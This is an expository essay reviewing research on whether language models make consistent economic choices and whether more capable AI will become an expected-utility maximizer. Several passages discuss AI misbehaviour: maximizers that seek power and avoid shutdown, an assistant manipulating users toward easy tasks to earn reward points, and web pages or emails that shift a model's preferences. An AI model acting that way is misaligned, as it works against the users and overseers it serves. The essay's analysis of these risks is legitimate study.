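In 2023 Yiting Chen and three colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, budget problems involving risk, waiting for money, sharing with someone else, and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments.

GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and the test was not very demanding. Each problem involved only two goods, and in that case anyone who passes Samuelson's test for pairs of purchases also passes the stricter tests for longer cycles, like the one with the apple, pear and plum. The experiment also used few budgets, which left little room for inconsistent choices. Chen and colleagues found that the scores depended on how they worded the problems.

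Wen (2025) later found that giving a model a role, such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist", made it considerably less likely to satisfy GARP. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, because it isn't clear that a model's choices as an economist should agree with its choices as a biologist. Ross's definition left open this question of which choices belong to the same agent. When we test a language model, the agent may be the model together with its prompt.

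### Do larger models have utility functions?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2025. They described many possible outcomes in words, showed models two at a time, and required them to say which they preferred. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

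matched the models' answers as closely as possible. Φ converts a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a variance of ½, for example, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

A good fit is a real finding because the formula has to account for all 4,950 pairs of a hundred outcomes with only 200 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues tested models mostly from 2024, ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The formula fitted larger models better, and these models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Andrews considers the original finding contested, and cites a 2026 study by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar that found substantial remaining incoherence.

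One criticism is that a forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference. Presenting the options in both orders exposes a model that always picks the first one, since its results average out to a tie, but it doesn't expose a model that picks whichever sentence sounds more pleasant. Such a model would rank all the outcomes consistently without caring about any of them, and we could infer little from the ranking about what it would do to bring one of them about.

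Giving a model a way to decline may not solve this problem. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, whether it preferred $20 or $30, and allowed the answer "Indifferent". The model reasoned in writing that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, and decided to respond "Indifferent". It then chose the $30. A researcher who looked only at the answer would have recorded an ordinary preference for more money.

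### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

Averaging can also make unstable choices look like a stable ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They queried the models, all released in 2025, between January and April 2026 with reasoning switched off.

Each question described two wrongs, and the model had to say which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, among them loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, so there were 21 pairs of principles to compare. Wasson and colleagues repeated the comparisons with six groups of examples, from severe to mild, and presented each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all.

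They used three standards:

- A set passes the weak standard if some ranking of the seven principles agrees with the model's more likely answer to every question.
- It passes the strict standard if the model also gives that answer at least 90% of the time.
- It passes the mixture standard if the model could have produced the answers by switching at random among several rankings, each of them transitive.

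Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak standard, 8 the strict one and 13 the mixture standard. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in 6.

Wasson and colleagues regard these results as poor, but 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. If coin flips determined which wrong was worse in each pair, only about one set in 400 would pass the weak standard (7! rankings out of 2²¹ possible patterns). However, transitive choices can merely reflect the order of the options. If the questions always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always chooses the wrong listed first will produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the sequence will reverse the ranking.

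In one group of examples, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad when the order was reversed. Across all the models, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

These differences largely disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now passed both the weak and mixture standards, and all four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

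An invented example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose a model compares three wrongs in two different orders:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | C worse than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 35% |

In the original order, the model usually ranks A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A, which forms a cycle. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. The averages still rank A worst, then B, then C.

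Averaging over both orders is still a sensible way to remove a bias toward the first option, and the result may reflect a real tendency. But anyone who uses the model sees its answer in only one order. The models may also share a ranking simply because they ranked these particular examples by severity rather than by principle. Human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every group.

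### Twelve models choose a portfolio

Choices about money provide clearer evidence. In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models questions such as whether they preferred a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, or one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

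The seven open models were Llama 3.1 (in two sizes), Gemma 2, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Qwen3 (in two sizes). The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 in 2026.

Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse in both respects. Their choices among three portfolios were also nearly always transitive. They did much worse on two other tests. In one, options A and B were the same portfolio, so a model should choose each letter half the time. In the other, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two, which should not change the odds between those two. A score of 1 is perfect on all three tests shown here:

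| | Transitive | Same portfolio twice | Unaffected by a bad third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

A score of zero for identical portfolios means that the model almost always chose the same letter. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster found that the order changed the choice only when the options were about equally good, so a mistake would usually make little difference.

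The last column concerns a model's odds, which can change a lot without changing its favorite option. A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of three, for example from 90:1 to 30:1. An expected utility maximizer has to keep the same ranking when a bad option is added, but the axioms don't require it to keep the same odds, so a low score is weaker evidence against expected utility than it looks. The condition that odds stay the same, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

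Llama 3.1 8B's high scores are also misleading. It barely distinguishes good portfolios from bad ones, so its odds of choosing either stay close to even whatever the researcher changes. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, it would choose a portfolio with a 15% return over an equally volatile one with a 5% return only about 58% of the time. Gemma 4 would almost always choose the better one.

The transitivity scores should be read with similar caution, because Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before calculating them. Suppose a model's score for a letter rises by 2 if the letter comes first and by 0.5 if it stands for portfolio X instead of portfolio Y. When X comes first, its score is 2.5 higher than Y's, and the model chooses X 92% of the time. When Y comes first, its score is 1.5 higher than X's, and the model chooses Y 82% of the time. The averaged data show a preference of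 0.5 for X, even though the model usually chooses whichever portfolio comes first.

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Consider a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 35%. The two are equally good if β is about 0.0042. Qwen3 8B has a β of 0.0031, so it should take the riskier one, while Ministral 3, with a β of 0.0114, should take the safer one. Someone who delegates an investment without specifying how much risk to take will therefore get a different portfolio depending on the model.

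An expected utility maximizer could have this formula, and it fits most of the open models' choices well. But Buchanan and Foster described the portfolios only by their return and risk, without listing the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They did not test whether the models would choose like Allais's participants.

### What happens when a model reasons first

*Sparks of Rationality* comes closer to testing expected utility theory. Tak and colleagues tested all four of the theory's axioms on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, small open models from 2024 and 2025. They compared models that answered immediately with models that first wrote out their reasoning, which AI developers call "thinking".

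- *Completeness.* They asked each question in both orders, for example whether the model preferred $100 today or $105 tomorrow. It failed if it refused to compare the options or if its answer depended on the order.
- *Transitivity.* They asked about three options in pairs, including moral ones, such as whether it was morally better to tell a lie that saves a life or to stay silent and let someone die.
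- *Continuity.* They offered $20 for certain or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, and raised p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The model should switch from the sure sum to the gamble once and never switch back.
- *Independence.* They checked whether the model's choice between two options stayed the same when they mixed both with a third. In one example, the model had to choose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

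Across the model families, models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often. But the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize monetary gain, so they mainly tested whether the model could pursue a goal it had been given. The independence example was also easy, since anyone who wants more money will prefer $30 to $20 at the same odds. Allais's lotteries are harder because they require choosing between a guaranteed prize and a chance at a larger one.

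Tak and colleagues also offered models gambles without telling them what to aim for. After reasoning, Qwen3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure amount. It weighted probabilities nearly as stated and showed little sign of weighting losses more than gains. In these respects it resembled a risk-neutral maximizer more than the people whose choices prospect theory describes. The choices of models that answered immediately often depended little on expected value.

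The models that reasoned first still made some choices that seem inconsistent with expected utility maximization. They almost always preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mix. This looks like the preference Ellsberg described, but the sample question offered a prize for drawing a red ball, whichever urn the model chose. A model that believed the unknown urn contained fewer red balls than black would be right to avoid it. The choice would contradict expected utility maximization only if the model also avoided that urn when the prize was for drawing a black ball.

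Prompts also had a large effect. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the expected gain was large, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. So a model can choose fairly consistently under each of two prompts but behave as if its utility function had changed between them. An email or web page that an AI system reads during a task also becomes part of its prompt, so someone else may be able to change its apparent preferences without making its choices look inconsistent.

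### Taking money from a model

*Sparks of Rationality* reports that the tested models named lower prices for selling a mug than for buying one, which would make them easy to exploit. Suppose a model will pay up to $12 for a mug and will sell it for $10. A trader can sell it the mug for $12, buy it back for $10 and repeat this until the model runs out of money. People usually ask for more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy it, which makes them trade too little but doesn't let anyone exploit them this way. Tak and colleagues suggest that developers have trained the models to be so helpful that they quote fair prices instead of looking after their own interests. The prices were hypothetical, so the result shows a vulnerability only in the models' answers.

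Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used models' intransitive preferences to construct money pumps and the models' inconsistent probabilities to construct Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 50% chance to no rain. It should then pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of bets that guarantees a loss exists if and only if the stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

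Andrews proposes measuring the inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit:

L = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the size of the bet on it, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. In the example, L is 0.05, which is the sure profit of 10 cents divided by the two tickets' combined face value of $2.

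Andrews cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues that found substantial inconsistencies between related forecasts, even in models that reasoned at length. The models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

Even a model with consistent probabilities and consistent preferences might not use those probabilities when acting on its preferences. Yamin and colleagues reported in 2026 that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. Echenique and Saito's condition would test whether a model's choices combine its beliefs and preferences consistently, but Andrews found no one who had applied it to a language model.

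### Training a model to be consistent

Under Andrews's proposal, a developer would generate many artificial choice problems, record the model's answers, and add a penalty for contradictions to the model's existing training loss. The penalty could be 1 − CCEI for budget problems and L for probabilities. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

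Andrews has not tested the penalty in a training experiment. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, warn that it might interfere with the rest of training in unexpected ways, and that someone has to decide how much weight to give it. On budget problems, a model could avoid the penalty by splitting every budget in the same proportions, whatever its user wanted. Andrews accepts that a perfectly consistent model may still have terrible goals, and proposes the penalty as an addition to other forms of training.

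Aguiar and Kashaev instead used economic theory to generate training data for Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers and does not chat or make purchases. They created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each of whom divided a budget among three goods 50 times at changing prices. Their program drew each basket at random and normally kept it only if it was consistent with the shopper's earlier baskets under GARP.

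After training on these perfectly consistent shoppers, Chronos-2 used the first 35 choices of each of 154 real people in an earlier experiment to predict their later choices. Its error was 31% lower than before training for the next choice, and 17–18% lower over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. The training helped even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP over all 50 choices.

That result is useful to economists who forecast demand, but it doesn't make an AI system's own choices more consistent. The improvement over the original Chronos-2 also doesn't show by itself that GARP was the main reason for it, since a model might also learn a good deal from Becker's random shoppers, who buy less of a good when its price rises.

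Buchanan and Foster did change a language model's own choices. They chose a target for β and calculated how strongly a model with that level of risk aversion should favor one portfolio over the other in each pair. They then adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to make its scores match these targets as closely as possible. They did this once with a β of 0.0001, which makes a model nearly indifferent to risk, and once with 0.0045, about half of the model's original risk aversion.

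On portfolios that Llama had not seen in training, the estimated values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the standard errors they report, both fall slightly outside. The differences are too small to matter to an investor. Training also nearly eliminated the bias between identical portfolios. Sensitivity to a bad third option decreased with the first target but increased with the second, where the score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

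So developers can build a system that behaves much like an expected utility maximizer, at least for one narrow kind of decision. Buchanan and Foster trained and tested the model on the same kind of question, so we don't know whether it would show the same attitude to risk when it chooses an insurance policy or when an investor describes the portfolios in ordinary conversation.

Models may also become more consistent without being trained for consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, in which models rewarded for forecasting events correctly also made forecasts that contradicted one another less. This is some evidence that training for good performance removes inconsistencies, though only those that reduce the reward.

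### From single answers to long tasks

The evidence that current AI systems choose like expected utility maximizers is strongest for the simplest parts of the theory. When the options are sums of money or portfolios, recent models generally prefer more money to less and seldom have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Small models that reason before choosing can also come close to maximizing expected value. Models have been tested on the independence axiom with easier problems than the ones people fail. Their moral choices fit a stable ranking much less well, although GPT-5.2 did better than the other four models that Wasson and colleagues tested.

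In all these experiments, models answered short questions. An AI agent that books a trip or writes a program makes hundreds of decisions, and each one depends on a prompt that includes what it has done and read so far. It may do better than the tests suggest, because it can reason, keep notes and check its work. Buchanan and Foster tested models without any of these advantages, as did Wasson and colleagues, and both papers leave open whether their results would hold for models that deliberate.

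An agent may also do worse outside the experiments. The researchers controlled the order of the options and could cancel its effect by asking again in a different order, but an agent that shops online sees products in an order that a seller may have chosen. If two products are almost equally good, the seller can win the sale by listing its own first. The agent loses little on each purchase, but the seller could do this to every copy of the same model.

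Another difference is that a model that answers "B" doesn't have to do anything to get B. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' stated values did not predict their later judgments. To test whether an agent has preferences over results, we could give it a limited budget of time or money and see what it gives up to get one result over another. We could then change the prices and check its choices for contradictions, as economists do with shoppers. For Omohundro's prediction to hold, the agent would have to be consistent on such a test and also care about results beyond its current task. None of the single-answer experiments can show whether it cares about such results.

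## Will more capable AI systems come closer to the ideal?

Long before anyone could test a language model for consistency, Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems would adopt utility functions, because inconsistency is costly. In the transcript of his Memphis talk that Self-Aware Systems published, he imagined a chess program that should also play checkers. The program has to decide which game to play next, so it needs some way to weigh one against the other. Yudkowsky later gave the argument its best-known form, which goes roughly like this:

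1. An agent that violates the expected utility axioms can end up losing something for nothing.
2. Capable systems or their developers will notice such losses and remove the cause.
3. Capable systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

The argument resembles Mises's deductions from the fact that people act. It starts from a premise that is hard to deny, that nobody wants to lose something for nothing. But it reaches a definite conclusion only with further assumptions about which options an agent can compare, what it remembers, who offers it trades, and how much effort it takes to be consistent. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

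### Does every violation lead to a loss?

The 1944 theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, although people often credit it with proving step 1. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, describes the theorem as showing that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems usually cited for step 1 proves it. Savage's theorem doesn't involve losses either. De Finetti's result about guaranteed losses concerns an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, links avoiding inferior strategies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

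That leaves money pumps, which depend on how the agent trades. Thornley concentrated on completeness. Suppose a charity's AI system has to choose between a program that teaches 100 people to read and one that helps 100 people live to sixty, and it prefers neither. If it considered them equally good, it would prefer the first program if that program taught 101 people instead. If it still has no preference, there is a gap in its preferences, which violates completeness.

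A trader could try to exploit the gap. The trader offers the health program in exchange for the system's reading program, and the system accepts because it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers a reading program for only 99 people in exchange for the health program. The system has no preference between these either, so it may accept and end up with 99 readers when it could have kept 100.

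The system can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It remembers giving up 100 readers, so it refuses 99 and keeps the health program. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred 99 readers to the health program. The rule also won't force it to act against its preferences in longer series of trades, if it knows the offers in advance and its strict preferences are transitive. Trading only for something strictly better would also prevent the loss, but a system that did this would have refused the first trade, and would have missed out if the second offer had been a program for 110 readers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that Petersen worked out a formal version of this defense in 2023.

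Gustafsson, who defends the money pumps, holds that only the options still available can make a choice irrational. On his view, once the program for 100 readers is gone, the system has no reason to reject 99 readers. This is a serious objection if the question is what an ideal reasoner should do. But step 2 is a forecast, and a developer could build a system that follows the rule whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

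A better reply to Thornley is that a system following the rule behaves more like an agent with complete preferences as it gives up more options, although this process could take a very long time. After the first trade, for example, it acts as if the health program were better than 99 readers. The rule also requires memory. An assistant that starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones could accept the first trade on Monday and the second on Tuesday.

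Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences may escape those too. Escape is harder for the traveler whose strict preferences run in a circle, because the rule would stop her from paying to return to Amsterdam, but only by making her refuse an exchange she prefers. Avoiding such cycles is the part of step 1 with the best support.

Continuity has weaker support. The philosopher Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found a money pump that forces agents to satisfy it. The closest argument concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some catastrophe, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but the agent avoids some risk by paying, so the loss isn't guaranteed. Bales suggests that we could either drop continuity and use a more general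 theory, which would probably rule out less behavior, or keep it as a simplification, as economists do with many of their assumptions.

### Is it worth removing every inconsistency?

Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing a city for a new office:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
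|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Director 2 | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Director 3 | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Each director has consistent preferences, but the board prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, each by two votes to one. Bales infers that the danger of exploitation must be either small in practice or outweighed by the benefits of voting.

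He thinks the same may be true of AI. To run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods. Even a consistent system is vulnerable to fraud and to traders who know more than it does. Developers might therefore protect a system better by teaching it finance than by removing its last few inconsistencies.

Consistency also takes computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, who showed that agents can efficiently compute consistent choices for some simple classes of utility functions but not for many others. An agent with a harder utility function has to either approximate or keep its choices consistent by giving up on doing even approximately well by its original standards.

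Bales concludes that the argument fails as a proof but supports the weaker claim that advanced systems will probably come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Yudkowsky's own claim that optimization will remove the incoherence humans could easily predict.

However, Bales may underestimate the losses. A system that keeps paying to move its files in a circle between three data centers wastes money even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Anyone who finds a profitable inconsistency in a popular model can exploit every copy. Bales mentions that adversaries might obtain a system's code, which would make some forms of exploitation easier than they are with people.

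Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a stronger case for the pressure, in answer to Shah's point that any behavior fits some utility function. In one of her examples, an assistant agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting use to the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered.

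Suppose the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently each time. Then it is wasting something it wants, even if an observer can invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes, so the assistant or its developer has a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace thinks the correction would probably be a fixed value for morning classes, rather than a new preference for odd sequences of contracts. The assistant would then pursue the same things with less waste, so she thinks that pressure toward consistency is also pressure toward pursuing goals effectively.

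Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people still choose like Allais's participants, and a system may contain nothing that resembles preferences. A system can also stop one kind of waste without becoming consistent in general. The assistant could learn never to downgrade a contract it has just upgraded, much as participants in money-pump experiments may have learned only to price long shots lower.

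### Would developers want a maximizer?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility theory both as a description of advanced AI and as a standard for designing it. They give two reasons developers might deliberately leave gaps in a system's preferences. First, people's own preferences have gaps. If a user hasn't decided between two careers, an assistant with a complete ranking might steer them toward the one it ranks higher. Second, gaps could make a system safer, since theoretical work has shown that maximizers with many kinds of utility functions tend to seek power and avoid being switched off.

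They recommend building systems that resemble tools, which are consistent within a task but have no preferences about which task they get. Giving the system a separate goal for each task isn't enough. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for every request it completes and is built to maximize its total points. If an easy request takes a minute and a hard one takes an hour, it can earn points 60 times as fast by persuading its user to ask for easy things. To remove this incentive, the developer has to keep the system from comparing points earned on different tasks.

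But a system that can't compare tasks can't decide how to divide its time between them, which was Omohundro's point about chess and checkers, so someone has to decide for it. Users who want to delegate a whole project may prefer a system that decides for itself. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique of research discussed below, points out that the leading AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore show that developers have an alternative to building maximizers, but not that they will choose it.

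### Three routes to consistency

Grace names three ways in which the costs of inconsistency could change AI systems: the systems could reform themselves, the processes that create them could favor consistency, or consistent systems could win in competition. We can compare her routes with what economists have found about people and firms if we separate training from deliberate design:

| | Training | Self-correction | Deliberate design |
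|---|---|---|---|
| Economic counterpart | Market selection | Individual learning | None that is close |
| What earns a reward | A high score on the training tasks | Success by the system's own standards | Usefulness to developers and users |
| Do errors cost the system anything? | Only if they lower its score | Yes, if it cares about what it loses | Often not, since users bear the cost |
| Does the behavior extend to new situations? | Mainly to similar ones | Uncertain, and often narrowly in people | Uncertain without further tests |

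Training has two advantages over market selection. Competition can favor only rules that some firm already uses, whereas training changes the rule in small steps, so a consistent model can develop from inconsistent ones. A model's weights also stay the same until someone changes them, while the Mumbai factories gradually dropped many of their new practices. But training can get stuck on a rule that no small change improves, even when a better rule exists, like Alchian's grasshopper on top of one rock with a higher one nearby. Training also doesn't push a model to drop inconsistencies that don't affect its score, such as choosing between equally good portfolios by the order in which they appear.

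Omohundro thought AI systems would approach the ideal by correcting themselves. People became more consistent when they repeated a decision, quickly saw the result and suffered the consequences of their mistakes. An AI system can repeat a decision far more easily than a person can. A golfer rarely has enough similar putts to detect the effect of his caution, but a program could run thousands of simulated trials and compare the results.

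A system can find a contradiction and still not know how to resolve it. Suppose a system with the board's circular preferences is designing a successor. It can break the circle by making the successor prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The successor will then pay to exchange Amsterdam for Cardiff, which the original system considers a change for the worse. By its own standards, the original system may do better to give the successor the same circular preferences. Bales doubts that we should expect systems to modify themselves just to avoid exploitation.

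Deliberate design has no close counterpart in economics. An employer can offer a manager a bonus for higher profits, but nobody can edit a person's preferences. By contrast, Buchanan and Foster changed a language model's attitude to risk by adjusting its weights. Developers who want consistent systems can therefore aim for consistency directly.

Users may create pressure for consistency even if the system has no reason of its own to change. In another of Grace's examples, a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be consistent by its own standards, but together they have wasted money, so the user has a reason to want a different AI. But this pressure favors agreement with the user, which isn't the same as satisfying the axioms. For example, an assistant that faithfully copied someone who chose like Allais's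 participants would violate the independence axiom.

### Does consistency grow with capability?

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that, contrary to the coherence argument, smarter agents are less coherent. He tested this "hot mess theory" by surveying 14 acquaintances with a scientific background. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five participants then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a different six ranked them by coherence, which included how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behavior.

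Participants in Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked the more intelligent living creatures, organizations and machine learning models as less coherent. But this shows only what 11 people thought, and the six who ranked coherence often disagreed. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that crows may seem less coherent than sea anemones just because we understand less of what crows do. One objection to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was that AI develops very differently from people and animals, so their pattern may not apply to AI.

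There is some evidence that intelligence makes consistency harder. Bales cites work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who noted that many animals come close to satisfying axioms that people violate. One explanation is that intelligent creatures make finer distinctions. An animal that distinguishes 10 outcomes has to rank only 45 pairs consistently, but one that distinguishes 1,000 has to rank nearly 500,000. However, the Dutch experiment found that people with more education were slightly more consistent.

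Less coherence also needn't make a system less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested multiplying an agent's capability by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 90% to 50%, the product rises from 9 to 50.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The group, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into a consistent part and a random part:

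error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

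Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. A larger share of the error was random on tasks that took models longer. This could mean that long tasks are harder, so they also compared attempts at the same task. When an attempt used more reasoning or more actions than the median, a much larger share of the error was random, although these attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones.

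The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had a lower random share of error than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the target, but their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (random error). Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

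The online critique objected that the random share stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments, and it also objected to using that share to measure coherence. Suppose a model's bias² falls from 6 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 2. The model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the random share rises from 40% to 67%. But a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no random errors. In a reply, someone involved in the research agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for advanced AI.

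We also can't learn much about preferences from this measure. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief, not a desire to be wrong. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear goals, so they didn't test what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. They worry that, in that case, consistent errors would come to dominate as models become more capable.

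They also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that AI systems will become maximizers: optimizers make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that change over time. But as the critique points out, systems that write grammatical English also make up a tiny fraction, and developers have built those, because training doesn't pick systems at random.

Tests of preferences give more support to the coherence argument. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and in *Sparks of Rationality*, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can answer short questions about its preferences consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes in a long programming task.

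Averaging repeated answers can reduce the random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a single answer has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4, 80% of its error is random. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to 0.125, so only 11% of the remaining error is random. A system that averages its answers this way will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be consistent. The method works less well for agents that act in the world, because they can't average actions they have already taken, such as sending an email.
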